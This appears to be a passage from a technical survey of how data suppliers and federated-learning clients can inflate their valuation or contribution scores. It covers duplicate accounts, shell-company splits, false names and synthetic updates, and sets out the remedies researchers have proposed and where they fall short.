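| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Language model, added parameters only | 17–31 seconds | 2–4 days |
| VeriLoRA | Language model with 13 billion parameters, added parameters only | About 250 seconds | 29 days |

In tests by Liang and colleagues, proving the training of a logistic regression model with about 1,000 parameters took 10 minutes, and computing the commitments took another hour. The image models that Yadav and colleagues attacked were 20 to 200 times larger.

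Proving the full training of the largest models is far from feasible with these methods. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that it would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. They propose that the trainer publish commitments to intermediate results during training and later prove only steps that an auditor picks at random. They expect this to add 2–10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs, and forecast a working proof of concept within about three years.

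*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proving every training step from proving one property of the finished model, which takes less computation. Liang and colleagues offer a proof of the second kind, which certifies a model's loss on data the auditor chooses. They estimate that the proof would take 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, based on adding up separately timed operations. But it would give little protection against a doctored model that performs about as well as the honest one. For a linear model, proving that the average training gradient is close to zero would be more useful, and it requires one pass through the data instead of a record of every step.

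A trainer who must prove every step can still do many honest training runs and prove only the one that benefits them most, unless the parties fix the random seed, the learning rate and the stopping point in advance.

Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, add that proving a computation was correct does not prove that its scores are any good. They propose testing the scores against retraining:

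1. The auditor sends the trainer a list of random subsets of the training data, with a random seed for each, and secretly marks some of them.
2. The trainer trains a model on every subset and returns the models together with the proposed scores.
3. The auditor retrains the marked models and rejects the scores if any model differs.
4. The auditor estimates how well the proposed scores predict the models' outputs, and how well the best possible scores would. If the gap in mean squared error is at most $\varepsilon$, the auditor accepts.

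The comparison with the best possible scores matters because a buyer who halved every score to save money might still predict the outputs fairly well. Doctoring the model would not help the buyer pass this test, since the scores have to predict how freshly trained models behave.

The auditor must retrain a number of models proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, regardless of the dataset's size. But for a fixed $\varepsilon$, the test protects individual suppliers poorly when the dataset is large. Suppose outputs lie between −1 and 1, and each of 10,000 examples has an even chance of being in a subset. The root-mean-square of the best possible scores is then at most 0.01, but raising one example's score by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the error. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which already requires roughly 10,000 retrained models, a dishonest trainer could raise a typical example's score more than tenfold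 and still pass.

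## Copies, split accounts and false names in data valuation

Valuation methods such as the Shapley value divide a payment among a list of contributors. A supplier can also earn more by changing that list, without altering any example or tampering with the model. They might enter the same data twice, spread it over several accounts, or do both and disguise the copies.

### How a copy earns money

*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) gives the simplest case. Two sellers, A and B, hold identical data, and a model trained on it is worth 1 to the buyer. Whichever seller's data is added first brings the whole gain, and the other's adds nothing. Each seller comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

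Now A opens a second account and submits a copy of its data. Each of the three identical contributors comes first in two of the six possible orders, so each receives 1/3. A collects 2/3, and B's payment falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the model is no better. With $k$ copies, A collects $(k+1)/(k+2)$, so nine copies would give A 10/11 of the money.

Leave-one-out valuation removes this reward, because taking away any one of the three accounts leaves the model unchanged and so copies earn nothing. But A and B were each valued at zero even before any copying, although the buyer needed at least one of them. Agarwal and colleagues reject leave-one-out for this reason. It underpays any honest seller whose data overlaps with someone else's, because of the same redundancy that hides poisoned examples. A rival who obtains a seller's data can also enter a copy and cut that seller's payment to zero.

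Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, explain more generally why the Shapley value rewards copying. They assume data has diminishing returns and a copy adds nothing once the original or another copy is present, so only the first copy to arrive earns anything. Entering more copies makes the first one arrive earlier on average, when fewer rivals have supplied similar information, so it earns more.

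For example, suppose a seller with two rivals adds 3 if they arrive first, 2 if one rival is already there, and 1 if both are. These cases are equally likely, so the seller's Shapley value is 2. After the seller enters one copy, the chances that zero, one or two rivals precede the earlier of the two accounts are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The seller's total becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 3 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\times 1 = \tfrac{7}{3}.$$

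A second copy raises the seller's total to 2.5 and a third raises it to 2.6. Han and colleagues prove that the total keeps rising towards what the data would be worth on its own, which is 3 here, and that the first copy brings the largest gain. A seller whose data overlaps with nobody else's already receives that amount and has no reason to copy.

### Valuation that does not reward copying

One remedy is the Banzhaf value, which averages a contributor's marginal gain over every group of the others, weighting each group equally. Each extra account doubles the number of groups and so halves what each of the copier's accounts earns. With $k$ copies, the copier's total is $(k+1)/2^k$ times the original payment. The first copy leaves the total unchanged, and later ones reduce it.

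Agarwal and colleagues propose a different remedy, which keeps the Shapley value but multiplies each contributor's payment by a penalty for similarity to the others:

$$\text{payment}_i = \text{Shapley}_i \times \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{j \ne i} \text{similarity}(i, j)\Big).$$

Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting $\lambda = \ln 2$ is provably enough to make copying unprofitable, apart from small errors in estimating the Shapley values. The table applies each rule to the two identical sellers, with $\lambda = 1$ for the penalty.

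| Valuation rule | A and B before copying | A's total after one copy | B after A's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.50 each | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 each | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 0.50 each | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Shapley with similarity penalty | 0.18 each | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The last column shows a weakness in both remedies. Under the Banzhaf value, A can halve B's payment at no cost to themselves. Under the similarity penalty, A can cut B's payment by about three-quarters but loses half of their own. Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, call such a seller spiteful. They also point out that the penalty falls on honest sellers whose data is naturally similar. In this example, it withholds 63% of the money before anyone has copied anything.

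If the buyer pays out the withheld money by scaling up the Banzhaf payments of 0.50 and 0.25 until they add up to 1, A again receives 2/3 and is rewarded for copying. Agarwal and colleagues prove that when sellers are anonymous, no rule can both distribute all the revenue and remove the reward for copying. Here the buyer cannot tell which two of the three identical accounts belong to A, so a rule that distributes all the revenue must give each account 1/3.

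Han and colleagues tested these predictions on forest-cover records, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, using model accuracy as the measure of value. The copier's share rose with each copy under the Shapley value. Copying brought no gain under the Banzhaf value or under a modified Shapley value that gives less weight to small groups. They also prove that slightly altering the copies helps little. If an altered copy adds at most $\epsilon$ when another copy is present, disguising all $k+1$ accounts raises their total by at most $(k+1)\epsilon$ over exact copying.

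Falconer and colleagues aim for a stricter guarantee that copying changes nobody's payment. Their market sells features, the columns of a dataset, such as wind readings from neighbouring farms. Payment for a feature depends on how much the fitted model's predictions depend on it directly, and excludes any information it carries about other features. Their proof treats a copy as the original plus random noise. A linear regression with enough data gives the noisy copy a weight of zero, because the original carries the same information without the noise. The copy therefore earns nothing, and other payments stay the same.

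The proof does not cover exact copies, because the regression has no basis for favoring the original. Strongly correlated features also make the payments unstable when data is scarce. An honest seller whose instrument records a noisier version of someone else's signal looks the same as a copier and would earn nothing, even though their readings would be useful if the better ones disappeared.

### Splitting one dataset among shell companies

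A supplier can gain from extra accounts without copying any data. Buyers often value each supplier's dataset as a single contribution, because valuing every example separately takes a lot of computation. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) show in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* that a supplier can then raise the total value assigned to its data by splitting the dataset among several accounts. They call this a shell-company attack.

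Suppose that A and B each hold two different examples of similar quality, and that a model trained on $s$ examples is worth $U(s) = 1 - 2^{-s}$. All four examples together are worth 0.9375, so each supplier receives 0.469. If A puts each example in a separate account, B is equally likely to arrive before both accounts, between them or after both. B adds 0.75, 0.375 or 0.1875 respectively, an average of 0.4375. That leaves 0.5 for A, nearly 7% more than with a single account.

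B loses because the split introduces the middle case. B used to receive the average of 0.75 and 0.1875, which is 0.469, and the new case is worth only 0.375. Lee and colleagues prove that splitting pays on average whenever

$$g(s) - g(s+1) > g(s+1) - g(s+2),$$

where $g(s)$ is the average gain in performance from adding one more randomly drawn example to a training set of $s$. The condition holds when the gain from each extra example shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly, as it often does in machine learning.

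Their remedy, the Faithful Group Shapley Value, treats individual examples as the contributors and adds up their Shapley values:

$$\text{FGSV}(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \text{Shapley}(i).$$

In the case above, each of the four examples is worth 0.234, so A receives 0.469 in total whether its two examples sit in one account or two.

Lee and colleagues prove that no other method satisfies the usual Shapley conditions together with what they call faithfulness, the requirement that a group's value not depend on how the other data is divided. The reason is that if every example outside a group $S$ has its own account, faithfulness means that merging the members of $S$ cannot change what the outside examples receive. The total payment must also stay the same, so $S$ must receive exactly the sum of what its members would have received separately.

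The new rule pays small suppliers less. If one supplier holds one of the four examples and a rival holds the other three, the small supplier receives 30% of the money when each supplier counts as one contributor, but 25% under the Faithful Group Shapley Value. Splitting was profitable because the old rule favoured small contributors, and honest small suppliers lose that advantage along with those who split their accounts.

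Valuing single examples also requires scoring models trained on very little data, and such a score may be meaningless for a large model. Lee and colleagues suggest filling up small training sets with uninformative data, such as examples with shuffled labels. To save computation, they estimate a group's total value directly. For large training sets, they measure how performance changes when an example from the group replaces one from outside it. For a group that makes up a fixed share of $n$ examples, their method needs a number of performance measurements roughly proportional to $n$, while estimating every example's value accurately enough to add them up would need roughly $n^2$ scaling. In artificial games with 64 to 256 players and known answers, their method had the lowest average error of the eight they compared.

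They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 30 logos from each of four brands. When they split Google's logos into two accounts of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's, the two brands' combined shares rose substantially under the older rule. For images generated with the prompt "A logo by Vodafone", Google and Sprite each received a larger share than Vodafone. Under the new rule, the shares stayed stable.

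In a second test, they divided the records of 442 diabetes patients in seven ways by sex, age and body-mass index. Each of the three age groups ranked first in at least one division under the older rule, but the youngest always ranked first under the new rule. The new rule's formula guarantees this stability, so the experiments mainly show that the estimates are accurate enough to preserve it.

The guarantee assumes that the set of examples is fixed, but copying adds examples. If A and B each hold one example and the two are identical, A still collects 2/3 of the total value after entering a copy. Lee and colleagues suggest deleting duplicates first. They consider it an open problem to defend against both copying and splitting for any measure of performance.

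They also note that methods that stop people from copying their own data may still pay those who copy other people's. If one seller's data is worth 1 and a newcomer enters a stolen copy, the Banzhaf value gives each of them 1/2. If the buyer knows which data came first, the method in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the buyer require an original to come before its copies in every order the calculation considers, so that a stolen copy adds nothing.

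This requirement alone does not protect B when A copies its own data. Of the three orders of the accounts that put A's original before A's copy, two put A's original first, so A still collects 2/3 if the buyer counts the orders equally. The method also lets the buyer give contributors different priority weights, for example based on how much the buyer trusts them.

### False names and disguised copies

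Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, consider a supplier who may split data, copy it and disguise the copies. They begin with how a supplier can gain credit by splitting data that is useful only in combination. Suppose A's and B's data are worth 1 together and nothing apart, as with the two halves of a set of translations. Whoever arrives last completes the set and gets the credit. Each is last in half of the possible orders, so each receives 1/2. If A divides their half between two accounts and the model needs all three parts, each account receives 1/3 and A collects 2/3.

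The payments match those in the copying example, but A gains here because extra essential parts help A arrive last, whereas extra copies helped A arrive first. Copying would backfire here because, if A entered a full copy of their half, A's accounts would earn the credit only when B came first of the three, and their total would fall to 1/3.

Burnat and Davidson use this example to prove that no payment rule can both give every account its exact Shapley value and guarantee that no one profits from using false names. The Faithful Group Shapley Value is consistent with this result because it uses Shapley values for examples instead of accounts.

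Burnat and Davidson's own method, the quotient semivalue, values clusters of related data. (Semivalues are a family of averages of marginal gains that includes the Shapley and Banzhaf values.) It works as follows:

1. Link pieces of data that appear to be the same or to have a common source, using evidence such as file fingerprints, similarity scores or ownership records.
2. Treat all the pieces connected by a chain of links as one cluster.
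3. Replace each cluster with a standard version, for example by keeping one of several identical copies.
4. Compute the Shapley value, or another semivalue, with the clusters as contributors.
5. Divide each cluster's payment among the accounts that supplied it.

False names provably earn a supplier nothing extra if the attack leaves the clusters and their standard versions unchanged and the supplier's accounts together keep the same share of each cluster.

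The condition on shares is hard to meet. In the opening example, A's original, A's copy and B's data form one cluster worth 1, and if the three accounts divide it equally, A still collects 2/3. Dividing by the number of distinct examples requires a rule for who owns an example that several accounts submitted. A rule that credits the first to upload would pay B nothing if A uploaded first, even though B collected the data honestly.

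### What the clusters achieved

Burnat and Davidson tested the method on artificial data from eight suppliers with 60 examples each. The table shows the attacker's total payment as a multiple of what they would have earned honestly, averaged over 50 runs. The third column shows results from linking examples whose similarity is at least 0.99, and the last shows results with perfect knowledge of who owns each account.

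| Attack | Shapley by account | Clusters by similarity | Clusters by true owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split into three accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies under false names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near-copies under false names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Clustering by similarity stopped the copying attacks but not the plain split, because a split leaves no matching examples to link. A buyer would need other evidence that the accounts have the same owner, such as identity checks or licence records, which would reduce suppliers' privacy. Calculating the Banzhaf value by account removed the reward for all three attacks without clustering (multiples of 0.93, 0.70 and 0.70), but the resulting payments do not generally add up to the full value.

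Burnat and Davidson made near-copies that were easy to recognise, by adding a little random noise to the numbers that represent each example. They did not test real paraphrases or synthetic variants. They also measured only payments. If the buyer trains the final model on everything submitted, duplicates still count more than once.

### When the clustering is wrong

If the similarity threshold is too high, disguised copies end up in their own clusters, but if it is too low, the data of independent suppliers is merged. A few chance resemblances can then connect all the suppliers into one cluster. The near-copying attack gave these results on IMDB film reviews with four suppliers.

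| Similarity required for a link | Attacker's payment as a multiple of the honest payment |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.02 |
| 0.70 | 1.38 |
| 0.78–0.90 | 1.01 |
| 0.95 | 1.92 |
| No clustering | 1.90 |

Burnat and Davidson propose estimating the safe range of thresholds before using the method, based on the similarity of honest suppliers' data and of simulated near-copies. For the reviews, this gives 0.78 to 0.92. Because they had tuned the procedure on the reviews, they also tested it on a new image collection, STL-10. Thresholds in the predicted range worked, but the attack on STL-10 gained the attacker nothing even without a defence. The test therefore shows only that the procedure avoids harmful thresholds, which in this case were those of 0.65 or lower and would have doubled the attacker's payment.

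The range also depends on how heavily the copies are disguised. The simulated copies of reviews typically have a similarity of about 0.93 to the originals. Noise two and a half times as strong would lower this to about 0.71, which is below the level at which the method starts to merge honest suppliers. No threshold would then catch the copies without also merging some honest suppliers, though data altered that heavily might also be worth less.

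False links did more damage than missing ones. In a further experiment on artificial data, Burnat and Davidson started from perfect clusters and introduced errors at random. Removing 40% of the correct links raised the attacker's multiple from 0.96 to only 1.13. Adding false links between 20% of unrelated pairs raised it to 1.89, and adding them between 40% raised it to 2.46. Both were worse than using the Shapley value without clustering, which gave a multiple of 1.71.

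This happens because the method divides each cluster's payment equally among its accounts. If it wrongly merges A, who has three accounts, with B, who has one, A takes three-quarters of the joint payment. B, who is honest and has original data, loses money to a defence meant to protect them. In a repeat of the test with 20% false links, dividing by the number of distinct examples instead reduced the attacker's multiple from 1.80 to 1.38, though each example in that test had a clear owner.

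Burnat and Davidson suggest combining the two remedies by clustering copies and then adding up the clusters' Shapley values for each supplier. This would handle copies that the clustering detects and splits that leave the clusters unchanged, but clusters with several owners would still need a fair rule for dividing the payment.

Charging a fee for each account would discourage false names without anyone having to detect them. In the translation example, A's second account brings in an extra 1/6 of the total, the third 1/12 and the fourth 1/20, so a fee of 1/10 of the total would make a third account unprofitable. The fee would have to exceed 1/6 to deter a second account, but an honest supplier whose data was worth less than the fee would then have no reason to take part.

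## Inflating a participant's contribution in federated learning

In federated learning, several participants, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends them the current model. Each client trains it on its own data and returns an update to the parameters. The server then combines the updates into the next model, usually by taking an average weighted by how much data each client has. The server may also score each client's contribution, for example to divide the revenue from the model.

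*On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project involving competing pharmaceutical companies. Such companies want a good shared model, but they also compete for the credit.

A server in federated learning receives only parameter changes from each client. Unlike someone who buys data outright, it cannot inspect the examples or retrain the model on them, and the changes do not prove what data produced them, or whether any did. A client can therefore raise its contribution score by choosing which changes to send.

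### Helping some groups and hurting others

Calculating Shapley values requires models trained on parts of the data. The server doesn't have the data, so it must ask the clients to retrain. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a client can cheat at this stage by behaving differently for each group of data being evaluated. The final model already exists by then, so the cheating doesn't damage it.

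The attack works on any linear valuation. Linear means that if a performance measure is the sum of two others, each client's value is the sum of its values under those two. Any performance measure can be broken down into pieces that each concern a single group, so a client's value must be a weighted sum of the groups' performances:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \beta_i(S)\, v(S).$$

Here $v(S)$ is the performance of a model trained on group $S$. The weight $\beta_i(S)$ depends only on which data the group contains, so client $i$ can work it out in advance. The client increases its measured contribution by raising $v(S)$ for groups with positive weight and lowering it for groups with negative weight.

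Zheng and colleagues divide each client's data into blocks and value the blocks. Under the Shapley value, a client's weight for a group is positive if the client supplies a larger share of that group than of the whole dataset, and negative if it supplies a smaller share. Suppose that A holds two blocks, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and B holds one, $b$. A's total value is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{2}{3}v(a_1a_2b) + \tfrac{1}{3}v(a_1a_2) + \tfrac{1}{6}\big[v(a_1)+v(a_2)\big] - \tfrac{1}{6}\big[v(a_1b)+v(a_2b)\big] - \tfrac{1}{3}v(b).$$

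Suppose A holds data blocks $a_1$ and $a_2$, and B holds $b$. Any one block gives a performance of 0.4, any two give 0.6 and all three give 0.7. If A is honest, its value is 0.467 and B's is 0.233. To cheat, A secretly uses both of its blocks when the server asks for a model trained on $a_1$ alone, which raises performance from 0.4 to 0.6. A also adds noise to its data when the server asks for $a_1$ together with $b$, which lowers performance from 0.6 to 0.4. If A does the same with $a_2$, its value rises to 0.6 and B's falls to 0.1.

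Leave-one-out is easier to exploit because A can raise the value of $a_1$ just by degrading the model trained without it. Across several learning tasks, the attack raised the attacker's Shapley value by an average of 77% and its leave-one-out value by 97%.

The server could hide from A which other clients are in the group, but Zheng and colleagues found that an attacker can still profit by estimating the average weight. In the example, A could use both blocks whenever the server asks for one. This helps the model more when B is absent, which is when A's weight is positive, so A's value rises to 0.5.

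### Valuation that rewards honest retraining

Zheng and colleagues prove which linear valuations remove the incentive to cheat. The weights must be zero for every group that contains some but not all of a client's data, so that the client gains nothing by cheating in those groups. For groups that contain all of it, the client's own weight must not be negative, and the other clients' combined weight must not be positive. The client then does best by helping the model as much as it can.

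Their Truth-Shapley value meets these conditions. It calculates ordinary Shapley values, treating each client's whole dataset as one contributor, then divides each client's value among its blocks. In the example, A receives 0.45 and B receives 0.25. A can now affect only one retrained model in its own favour, the one trained on all of A's data, and A wants that model to perform well.

The proof assumes that each client believes its full dataset is the best it could use. Zheng and colleagues argue that a self-interested client with better data would already have used it in the main training. The guarantee is also Bayesian. Honesty maximises a client's expected value given its beliefs about the other clients, but it may turn out not to have been the best choice.

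Treating a whole dataset as one contributor brings back the problem of shell companies. If A puts $a_1$ and $a_2$ in separate accounts, its total rises from 0.45 to 0.467 without any cheating in the retraining. The original attack also becomes possible again, because the account that holds $a_1$ can secretly train on $a_2$ too, which violates the assumption that each client has no better data. Truth-Shapley therefore needs a way to establish who owns each account.

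Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism to handle a wider range of false reports, including duplicated and noisy data. It combines the Shapley value or a related average with a measure of data quality based on a validation set. They prove that the mechanism is fair and that truthful reporting is an equilibrium, so no client gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof covers Bayesian models, which represent uncertainty about their parameters as probabilities.

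A zero-knowledge proof that each retrained model used the requested data would also stop the attack, but it would not show that the data was genuine.

### Predicting everyone else's update

Many servers avoid retraining by scoring the updates they already have. The federated Shapley value, for example, measures how well different combinations of one round's updates perform on a validation set, then adds up the results over all rounds. A client sends a single update each round before the server forms any combinations, so it can't vary the update between them, but it can still send one that has little to do with its own data.

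Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *ACE*, presented an early attack of this kind. The malicious client does no training in most rounds. Instead, it predicts how the shared model is about to change and sends the prediction as its own update:

$$\hat{g}^t = g^{t-1} + H^t (w^t - w^{t-1}).$$

Here $w^t$ is the shared model in round $t$, $g^{t-1}$ is the previous combined update, and $H^t$ is the client's estimate of the curvature, calculated from the last few models it received. With one image classifier, the prediction took 0.004 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for honest training.

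The prediction gets credit because it adds the other clients' earlier work to combinations that exclude those clients, much as a seller can earn money by copying a rival's data.

Some servers instead score each client by the cosine between its update and the average update. A client can exploit this by making its update longer, which pulls the average towards it. If ten clients send perpendicular updates of equal length, each has a cosine of 0.32 with the average. If one client doubles the length of its update, its cosine rises to 0.55 and the others' fall to 0.28.

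ACE raised the attacker's score under five scoring methods. On Tiny ImageNet, the client ranked last of ten rose to second under a method that measures the accuracy of each client's own model. On CIFAR-10, when clients had unequal amounts of data, the worst client's share of the credit rose from 4.5% to 19.6% under a cosine-based method. Compared with honest training, the final model's accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points in the main tests, and sometimes it rose by more than 3.

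Xu and colleagues tested five ways of detecting malicious clients, and all of them did worse than picking a client at random. Four of the methods flag updates that differ greatly from the rest, and the fifth flags clients whose updates are suspiciously alike. The predicted updates were neither very different from the rest nor suspiciously similar to other updates.

Chen and Li (2026) describe similar results with disguised updates that add nothing to the model. In some cases, these updates received about 15–20% of the credit under common scoring methods.

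### Adding synthetic examples of missing classes

Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, developed an attack in which the client does train, but partly on invented data. It suits federations in which each client has examples of only some classes. The attacker needs a decoder, a pretrained network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into images. In each round, the attack works as follows:

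1. The client receives the shared model and estimates the direction in which it is moving, for example from how it changed since the last round.
2. It decodes a small batch of images from the latent vector and labels them with classes that are rare or missing in its own data.
3. It adjusts the latent vector over several steps to make the batch more useful for the attack.
4. It trains on its real data and the synthetic batch together.
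5. If the resulting update is too long or too unusual, the client shortens it or moves it closer to an ordinary one before sending it. It keeps the latent vector as the starting point for the next round.

The third step minimises a loss with three parts. Write $z$ for the latent vector, $u(z)$ for the update that the synthetic batch would produce, and $g$ for the estimated global update. The loss is

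$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \big(1 - \cos(u(z), g)\big) + \big|\,\lVert u(z)\rVert - \lVert g\rVert\,\big| + \text{CE}(z).$$

The first part makes the synthetic update point the same way as the global one, and the second makes it about the same length. $\text{CE}(z)$ is the shared model's ordinary classification loss on the synthetic images, which keeps them recognisable as the classes on their labels. (The paper's formula compares $g$ with the gradient, which points the opposite way from the update, but its description makes the intention clear.)

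Gao and colleagues tested the attack with ten clients, each with about 3,000 images from some of the classes. The attacker was the client that ranked last when everyone was honest. The table shows the results under the federated Shapley value for three datasets, including FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), and three image classifiers.

| Dataset | Classifier | Attacker's new rank | Attacker's new share of the credit | Model accuracy, honest → attack |
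|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 2 | 16.8% | 76.8% → 77.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 6 | 7.6% | 70.1% → 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 4 | 11.6% | 71.6% → 69.7% |
| FashionMNIST | ResNet-18 | 6 | 7.4% | 73.1% → 72.2% |
| FashionMNIST | WRN-28-10 | 7 | 8.9% | 64.5% → 60.1% |
| FashionMNIST | VGG16 | 5 | 10.7% | 73.2% → 69.6% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 6 | 9.3% | 84.1% → 81.2% |
| SVHN | WRN-28-10 | 7 | 9.5% | 75.7% → 77.7% |
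| SVHN | VGG16 | 6 | 12.6% | 83.5% → 81.1% |

The attacker's original share was 5.5% in the first row and almost zero in the others. The zeros exaggerate the gain, because Gao and colleagues subtract the lowest client's score from every score before calculating shares, which leaves that client with almost no share. The new ranks are more informative. The attack typically turned the worst client into an average one, and it earned more than an equal split of 10% in only four of the nine cases.

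Gao and colleagues say their attack preserves the model's accuracy, but accuracy fell by 1.9 to 4.4 percentage points in five cases and rose by 7.1 in another. Two of their tables seem to repeat the same test but differ by up to 3 points, so some of these changes may be noise. Cruder attacks lowered accuracy more. Mislabeling the attacker's data, for example, lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 12 points.

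The attacker's share and rank also rose under leave-one-out scoring, which was tested on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Adding more synthetic data raised the score further. Clients that already ranked near the top gained much less, presumably because they had fewer gaps to fill.

Part of the gain comes from imitating the global update. The last-ranked client rose to seventh place with 10.5% of the credit when it only copied the update's direction and length, and to fourth with 16.3% when it used the full attack. Gao and colleagues also adapted the Shadow and Outlier Attacks, which were designed for models trained in one place, to federated learning. These attacks moved the client to sixth and eighth place, respectively.

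The attack also lowered most honest clients' scores, though a few stayed the same or rose. Some scores had to fall because they were shares of a fixed total and the attacker took more of it. An honest client could therefore drop below a rival, or below a minimum score for staying in the federation, without any change in its own data.

Gao and colleagues tested only one defence, trimming, in which the server discards updates that lie far from the others. It identified the attacker at most 2% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Honest clients with unusual data probably stood out more than the attacker, whose update was designed to look typical. Monitoring accuracy would not reliably reveal the attack either, because accuracy sometimes rose.

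Gao and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see other clients' updates, but their algorithm takes its reference direction from the median of those updates, which makes it harder to judge how practical the attack is. An attacker who had to estimate the direction from earlier models might do less well.

### How the aggregation rule changes the scores

Contribution scores can also change when nobody cheats, because they depend on how the server combines the updates. Pejo and colleagues compared simple averaging with four alternatives. FedProx discourages clients from moving far from the shared model, and FedNova corrects for differences in how much training each client does. Krum and Zeno are meant to resist malicious clients. Krum uses only the update closest to its neighbours, while Zeno discards the updates that do least to reduce the loss on trusted data.

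In one test, five clients had similar CIFAR-10 images but different fractions of randomly reassigned labels. The table shows each client's share of the credit, averaged over ten runs.

| Scoring method and aggregation rule | 0% random labels | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, simple averaging | 21.5% | 21.3% | 20.6% | 19.3% | 17.3% |
| Cosine, Krum | 18.8% | 19.0% | 19.2% | 21.9% | 21.2% |
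| Approximate Shapley, simple averaging | 20.3% | 19.3% | 19.7% | 21.8% | 18.9% |

The cosine method ranked the clients correctly with simple averaging, but with Krum it gave the most credit to the two clients with the worst labels. Pejo and colleagues suspect that Krum could not select a good update when almost every client's data was noisy, so the cosine method gave credit for similarity to a bad update.

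The approximate Shapley values didn't reflect the quality of clients' data under either rule. With simple averaging, their standard deviations were 2.5 to 5.7 percentage points, larger than most of the differences between clients. A client with entirely random labels could therefore easily outscore one with clean data.

The other rules had less effect. In a test where one client held 51% of the data, its cosine-based share was 55.6% under simple averaging, FedProx and FedNova. Pejo and colleagues conclude that advanced rules distort scores substantially, but their clearest evidence is for Krum. Server operators who adopt Krum to resist poisoning should check how it affects payments.

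### What a better-informed client can achieve

Pejo and colleagues also tested two attacks by a client who can see everyone else's updates before sending its own. This is a strong assumption, though it could hold if the client hosts the server or colludes with the network provider.

In the self-improvement attack, the client also knows the server's entire validation set and uses gradient ascent to find the update with the highest score. On the Adult income data, with five clients whose data was similar, this raised the attacker's approximate Shapley value by 76% to 160% in single rounds. When the clients' data differed, the average gain was 54% to 68%, but the standard deviation across runs was about as large as the gain.

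The other attack lowers a chosen rival's score while trying to limit the damage to the model. It needs only 1–3% of the validation set. It worked better when the clients' data differed, because an update can then hurt one client without hurting the rest. On Adult, it changed the target's approximate Shapley value by about 1% or less in single rounds, compared with 17–31% on Fashion-MNIST when the clients had similar data.

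This attack is a poor way to make money, because the attacker's own score fell by more than the target's in every case. Repeating it is also easy to notice, since the model's loss grows over several rounds. The attack would suit a client that cares more about pushing out a competitor than about its own payment.

### When filling a gap is a real contribution

Pejo and colleagues argue that a client who uses the self-improvement attack deserves its higher score, because its update improves the shared model by the measure everyone agreed to, and the other clients benefit. The same argument could apply to synthetic examples. Engineers often use them to make up for missing data, and a client whose decoder can generate examples of a missing class may be adding information that the federation lacked. If the 7-point rise in accuracy on CIFAR-10 was not noise, it would be worth rewarding.

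But a fairer test for deciding payment is whether the final model is better than one trained without the client at all. Comparing accuracy with and without the attack is wrong for this purpose, because the model may improve when a client with bad data stops sending bad updates, as Xu and colleagues suggest happened with ACE. The server could have achieved the same improvement by removing the client. ACE should usually fail the fairer test, because its predictions contain only what the client learned from everyone else's updates. Synthetic examples could pass, but Gao and colleagues did not run the test. In six of their nine cases, the attacker's score rose while the model became less accurate.

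The test is a form of leave-one-out and shares its drawbacks, so a server might use it only on clients whose scores rise suddenly. If the decoder is public, the server could also generate the missing examples itself and check whether the client still adds anything.

The answer also depends on what the payment is for. Gao and colleagues give the example of hospitals that are paid according to how much each one helps a model recognise rare conditions. A hospital that has no patients with those conditions could raise its score by generating scans of them. It may have earned the money if the agreement pays for accuracy on a trustworthy test set. But if the payment is for access to real patients' records, the hospital has sold something it doesn't have, even if the model improves.
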